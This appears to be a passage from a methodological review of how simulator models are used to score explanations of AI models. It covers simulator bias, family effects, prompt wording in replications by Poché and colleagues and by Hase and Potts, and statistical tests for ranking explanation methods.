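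Weaker simulators may also gain more because explanations correct their bias towards predicting a changed answer. When the answer stayed the same, explanations reduced Qwen3-32B's wrong predictions of a change from 38.8% to 20.4%, but Gemini's only from 17.2% to 11.8%. If the task models kept their answers on, say, 70% of the pairs, this improvement would raise Qwen's overall accuracy by 12.9 points, which is more than its total gain. Qwen would then have become slightly worse at predicting real changes, while Gemini would have become slightly better. Researchers could check this by reporting accuracy separately for changed and unchanged answers.

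The analysis of wrongly predicted changes includes about 122,000 predictions from each of the three open-weight simulators, but fewer than 20,000 each from GPT-5 mini and Gemini. If the accuracy figures are based on the same predictions, some of the difference between the simulators could be due to their being tested on different items. The difference can't be attributed to size, because among the open-weight models, whose sizes are known, the largest had the lowest accuracy.

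A stronger simulator can still change a ranking if it can interpret some explanations that a weaker one cannot. For example, one method might state a crude rule in a sentence, while another gives a longer and more accurate account. A weak simulator might correct 30% of its errors with the crude rule and 20% with the longer account, while a strong one might correct 35% and 50%. The two simulators would rank the methods in opposite orders, and each ranking would be correct for the simulator that produced it.

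The choice of simulator could affect the paper's comparison of short explanations with the task models' longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning may have scored lower because the simulators had trouble finding the relevant parts. A simulator better at reading long texts might reverse the ranking. The researchers acknowledge that none of their simulators was state of the art.

### Simulators that share a family with the model

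A simulator related to the task model could have a higher or lower gain than an unrelated one. It might interpret the wording of the task model's explanations unusually well, which would raise its accuracy with explanations. But it might also predict the task model's answers unusually well without them, leaving less room for improvement.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Gemma-3-27B seemed to favour explanations from Gemma models, but the two OpenAI simulators did not favour those from GPT-5 models. Gemini 3 Flash seemed to give Gemini models relatively low scores. The researchers judged this from a chart of the results and did not test it statistically. They consider any bias small, and averaging the five simulators reduces it further. Four of the simulators were also among the 18 models, so a model sometimes predicted its own answers.

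The replication of ConSim has a similar overlap, because Qwen-3.5-9B judged rationales written by a smaller Qwen model and by a Llama model. The Qwen rationales won 57% of the comparisons. Poché and colleagues point out that this setup was not entirely fair, but the average difference between the two sets of rationales was only 0.0017 (p = 0.38).

Such a comparison cannot detect family bias anyway, because the Qwen rationales might really have been better. Researchers need simulators from both families. If s(Q, L) is the score when a Qwen simulator reads Llama's explanations, and so on, then

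family effect = [s(Q, Q) − s(Q, L)] − [s(L, Q) − s(L, L)]

The family effect is the lead of Qwen's explanations over Llama's with a Qwen simulator, minus the same lead with a Llama simulator. For example, if Qwen's explanations lead by 3 points with a Qwen simulator and by 1 point with a Llama simulator, the family effect is 2 points. If Qwen's explanations are better for every simulator, both leads grow equally and the difference stays the same. If the Qwen simulator is more accurate with all explanations, it raises Qwen's and Llama's scores equally, so its lead doesn't change. The replication tested its Llama simulator only with the Qwen rationales, so its results are not enough to calculate the family effect.

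The comparison of T5 and RoBERTa also doesn't isolate the simulator's effect, because the simulator and the task model always had the same architecture for ST-RE and ST-RA. Having each simulator predict the outputs of both task models would have shown whether RoBERTa's lower scores came from the simulator, the task model or the pairing.

### Rewording the prompt

Poché and colleagues rebuilt the original ConSim prompt and then reorganised it. The original listed all the example texts, then the concepts behind each one, then the classifier's predictions. It marked a concept's importance with symbols such as "++", and the simulator had to make all 20 test predictions at once. The new version put each example with its prediction and concepts and replaced the symbols with phrases such as "Highly supportive", and the simulator made one prediction at a time.

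With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, the new prompt significantly raised scores for eight of the ten prompt types. It made no significant difference for the simplest baseline, which contains only the task description and class names, and it lowered the score for the prompt that adds each class's important concepts to this baseline. Those concepts therefore probably appeared less useful as an explanation, although they had not changed.

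The effect also varied by dataset. Of 60 comparisons, one for each combination of dataset and prompt type, 33 showed a significant difference. The new prompt did better in 26 of these and the old one in seven. On Rotten Tomatoes, the new prompt did better in four comparisons and worse in three.

Poché and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between scores with the two prompts, for both the raw scores and their ranks. But they calculated it across all matched configurations, including different datasets and prompt types. A dataset that is easy with one prompt is probably easy with the other, and this alone can produce a high correlation. If two methods were tested on ten datasets of very different difficulty and swapped places on every one when the prompt changed, Spearman's ρ across the 20 scores would still be about 0.98.

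The order of the methods is better evidence that the ranking held up under the new prompt. Sparse autoencoders came first with both prompts, while independent component analysis and a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation swapped second and third place. The new prompt's ranking also included two more datasets, so the change in wording may not have caused the swap.

The prompt version that told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output, "even when you would otherwise disagree", also replaced the heading "Label" with "Model's prediction". Scores were generally lower with this version, possibly because the instruction led the simulator to change some of its answers without indicating where the classifier's answers differed. For example, if a simulator matches 68% of outputs on a two-class task and then reverses 10% of its predictions at random, its expected score falls to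 64.4%.

Hase and Potts gave their simulators a similar warning. They wrote in the prompt that the task model makes mistakes and that predicting the correct answer "will NOT work", even on questions that seem simple. They told the simulator to focus on how the model seems to understand the topic and how the new question differs from the original.

This simulator could follow such advice more easily because it saw the model's answer to a closely related question, and usually its reasoning, whereas the ConSim simulator had to infer a classifier's behaviour from at most 20 examples. Hase and Potts gave the warning both with and without the reasoning, so it should not favour either condition. They did not test the simulator without the warning, so the warning's effect is unknown.

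When they used a language model to write the changed questions, they also selected ones on which the simulator's own answer differed from the task model's. This makes it harder for the simulator to succeed by answering the question itself. But the selection is specific to that simulator, so a second simulator might get a higher baseline only because its own answers match the task model's on some of these questions. A fair comparison between simulators would need questions selected without using either of them, or questions on which both differ from the task model.

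Hase and Potts did compare simulators in another experiment, on whether a model's reasoning states that a hint in the prompt influenced its answer. They tried to improve the reasoning with two methods. One had a language model rewrite unfaithful reasoning for use as training data, and the other used only reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. Most simulators worked well with rewriting but led to very weak results with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-V3 worked best for reinforcement learning alone when it could reason before predicting.

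They used that simulator because it was the most favorable to reinforcement learning. Rewriting still scored higher, at 81% against about 67%, on kinds of hints not used in training. The score combines how often the simulator detects a hint's influence with how often it correctly finds none. A different simulator would have widened the gap, so rewriting would probably still have come first.

### Testing whether a ranking is stable

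Researchers should compare methods on the same items, because items vary much more than methods do. If two methods each give 70% accuracy on separate sets of 1,000 items, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. If they are tested on the same 1,000 items, and exactly one of the two predictions is right on 10% of them, the margin is about 2 points.

Poché and colleagues matched their comparisons in this way. For each pair of concept methods, they had 300 matched scores, each based on about 100 predictions, from prompts that showed the class names. As in the original study, they ranked the methods by win rate, counting ties as half a win. Sparse autoencoders had win rates of 60% to 66% against each of the other five methods.

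The average difference was small, though, at 0.013 to 0.018, or between one and two extra correct predictions out of 100. A win counts the same whether the margin is large or tiny. If individual differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the better method will win about 60% of the time. A method can even win most comparisons and have a lower average, for example if it wins 60 by one point and loses 40 by two.

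The sparse autoencoder's lead over each rival was statistically significant, but the test assumes that the 300 scores are independent. They came from ten combinations of dataset and classes, each with ten groups of seeds and three types of prompt, and the three prompts used the same test texts. If the standard deviation was about 0.05 and the scores were only as informative as 100 independent ones, a difference of 0.013 would have a p-value of about 0.01, which would no longer be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

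The correction is necessary because six methods form 15 pairs. If all the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 54%. The researchers used Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14, and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. Six of the 15 differences passed.

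None of the 45 differences between the ten attribution methods did. LIME came first, winning 55% to 62% of its comparisons, but its average lead over the other methods was at most 0.004. In Pruthi and colleagues' study, LIME was among the least effective methods. LIME's first place in the replication may be due to chance, since one of ten equally good methods would still come first, so the two results are weak evidence that the two kinds of simulator rank methods differently.

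Comparing significance tests from different simulators can be misleading too. Attributions gave a significant gain with Qwen-3.5-9B but not with Gemma or Phi, and this does not establish that Qwen benefited more. The gains might be almost identical, with one just above the threshold and the others just below. To test whether two simulators really disagree about methods A and B, researchers should calculate, on each matched item,

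(A − B with the first simulator) − (A − B with the second simulator)

and test whether the average differs from zero. Llama's disagreement with Qwen is much clearer, because three kinds of prompt produced significant gains with Qwen and significant losses with Llama.

Results can also change between repeated runs. Hase and Potts found that their simulators sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt, even with settings meant to make the output predictable, so they took the majority of three answers. They also ran each experiment with five seeds and resampled both the seeds and the test items when calculating p-values. If the 2020 study had done this, its margins of error would have reflected the ten-point change in MT-RE's score.

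Researchers can repeatedly draw a random set of simulators and items, recalculate the ranking and record how often each method comes first. With only four or five simulators, these frequencies will be imprecise, especially if several come from the same family.
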